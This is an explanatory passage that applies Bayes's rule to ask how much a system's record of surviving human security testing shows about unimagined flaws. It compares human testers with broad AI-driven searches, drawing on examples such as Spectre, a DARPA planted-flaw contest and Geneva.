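*AI safety mindset* points out that the fact that a system has survived every attack so far is only a probabilistic argument that it will survive the next one. To see how strong that argument is, suppose that before testing, a system has a 50% chance of having no usable flaw, a 30% chance of having a flaw of a known class and a 20% chance of having one of an unimagined class. Human testers have a 90% chance of catching the known kind and a 10% chance of catching the unimagined kind. They test the system and find nothing.

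The chance of a clean test is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.71. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the system has an unimagined flaw is now

0.2 × 0.9 / 0.71 ≈ 25%

The table compares this with a clean result from a broad search that catches the unimagined kind with probability 0.7 and the known kind with probability 0.9.

| | Before testing | After a clean human test | After a clean broad search |
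|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Flaw of a known class | 30% | 4% | 5% |
| Flaw of an unimagined class | 20% | 25% | 10% |

The human test cuts the total chance of a flaw from 50% to about 30%. But most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that no one imagined, which is the core of the argument about attackers.

The rise from 20% to 25% is less alarming than it looks, because the test found no sign of an unimagined flaw. It mostly ruled out the known kind, and the other two possibilities share the probability that this frees. The rise also depends on treating the three cases as exclusive. If a system could have both known and unimagined flaws, with independent chances of 30% and 20%, a clean human test would lower the chance of an unimagined flaw slightly, to about 18%, and a clean broad search would lower it to about 7%. In both versions, the human test gives very little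 evidence about unimagined flaws and the broad search gives much more.

Many human tests can add up to one broad search. If each new team has an independent 0.1 chance of catching the unimagined flaw, ten clean tests reduce the probability that it exists in the original example to about 12%. But if every team has the same blind spots, the tests after the first add nothing, and the probability stays at about 25%. A long record of surviving human attack is therefore stronger evidence if the attackers had different training and methods.

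Some of these inputs can be measured. People can estimate how often a search catches known kinds of flaw by planting some and counting how many it finds, as DARPA did in a contest. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, which is close to the 0.9 in the example. Ordinary fuzzers found 54%. Using that lower rate for the human test would raise the chance that a flaw of a known kind remains from 4% to about 17%. The 30% prior for known kinds of flaw can also be checked against experience. It is far too low for a program as large as Firefox, where one model's findings led to 271 fixes in a single release.

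The prior probability that a system contains a kind of flaw nobody has imagined is much harder to estimate. Spectre affected processors that had been on sale for about twenty years, so for those chips the right estimate would have been close to 100%. Most software has no comparable history, and nobody can count flaws of a class that hasn't been discovered.

Nobody can plant an unimagined flaw either, because planting it requires a description. The catch rates of 0.1 and 0.7 therefore haven't been measured directly, and the argument depends mostly on the gap between them. If a broad search had only a 0.2 probability of catching an unimagined flaw, a clean result would still leave a 23% chance that one exists, barely lower than after the human test. The results so far, of which Geneva's two narrow species are perhaps the best examples, don't establish a catch rate anywhere near 0.7.

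Testing whether an AI rediscovers known attacks is a rough substitute for testing whether it can find ones that people would miss. Geneva found 30 of 36 published tricks on its own, but its designers knew those tricks when they chose its four operations. A fairer experiment would train a language model only on text from before 2018, give it a processor from that period, and see whether it discovers anything like Spectre. Even this would only measure how often a model finds classes of attack that people later found. Classes that people would never find might be harder for a model too, or they might be where it does best.
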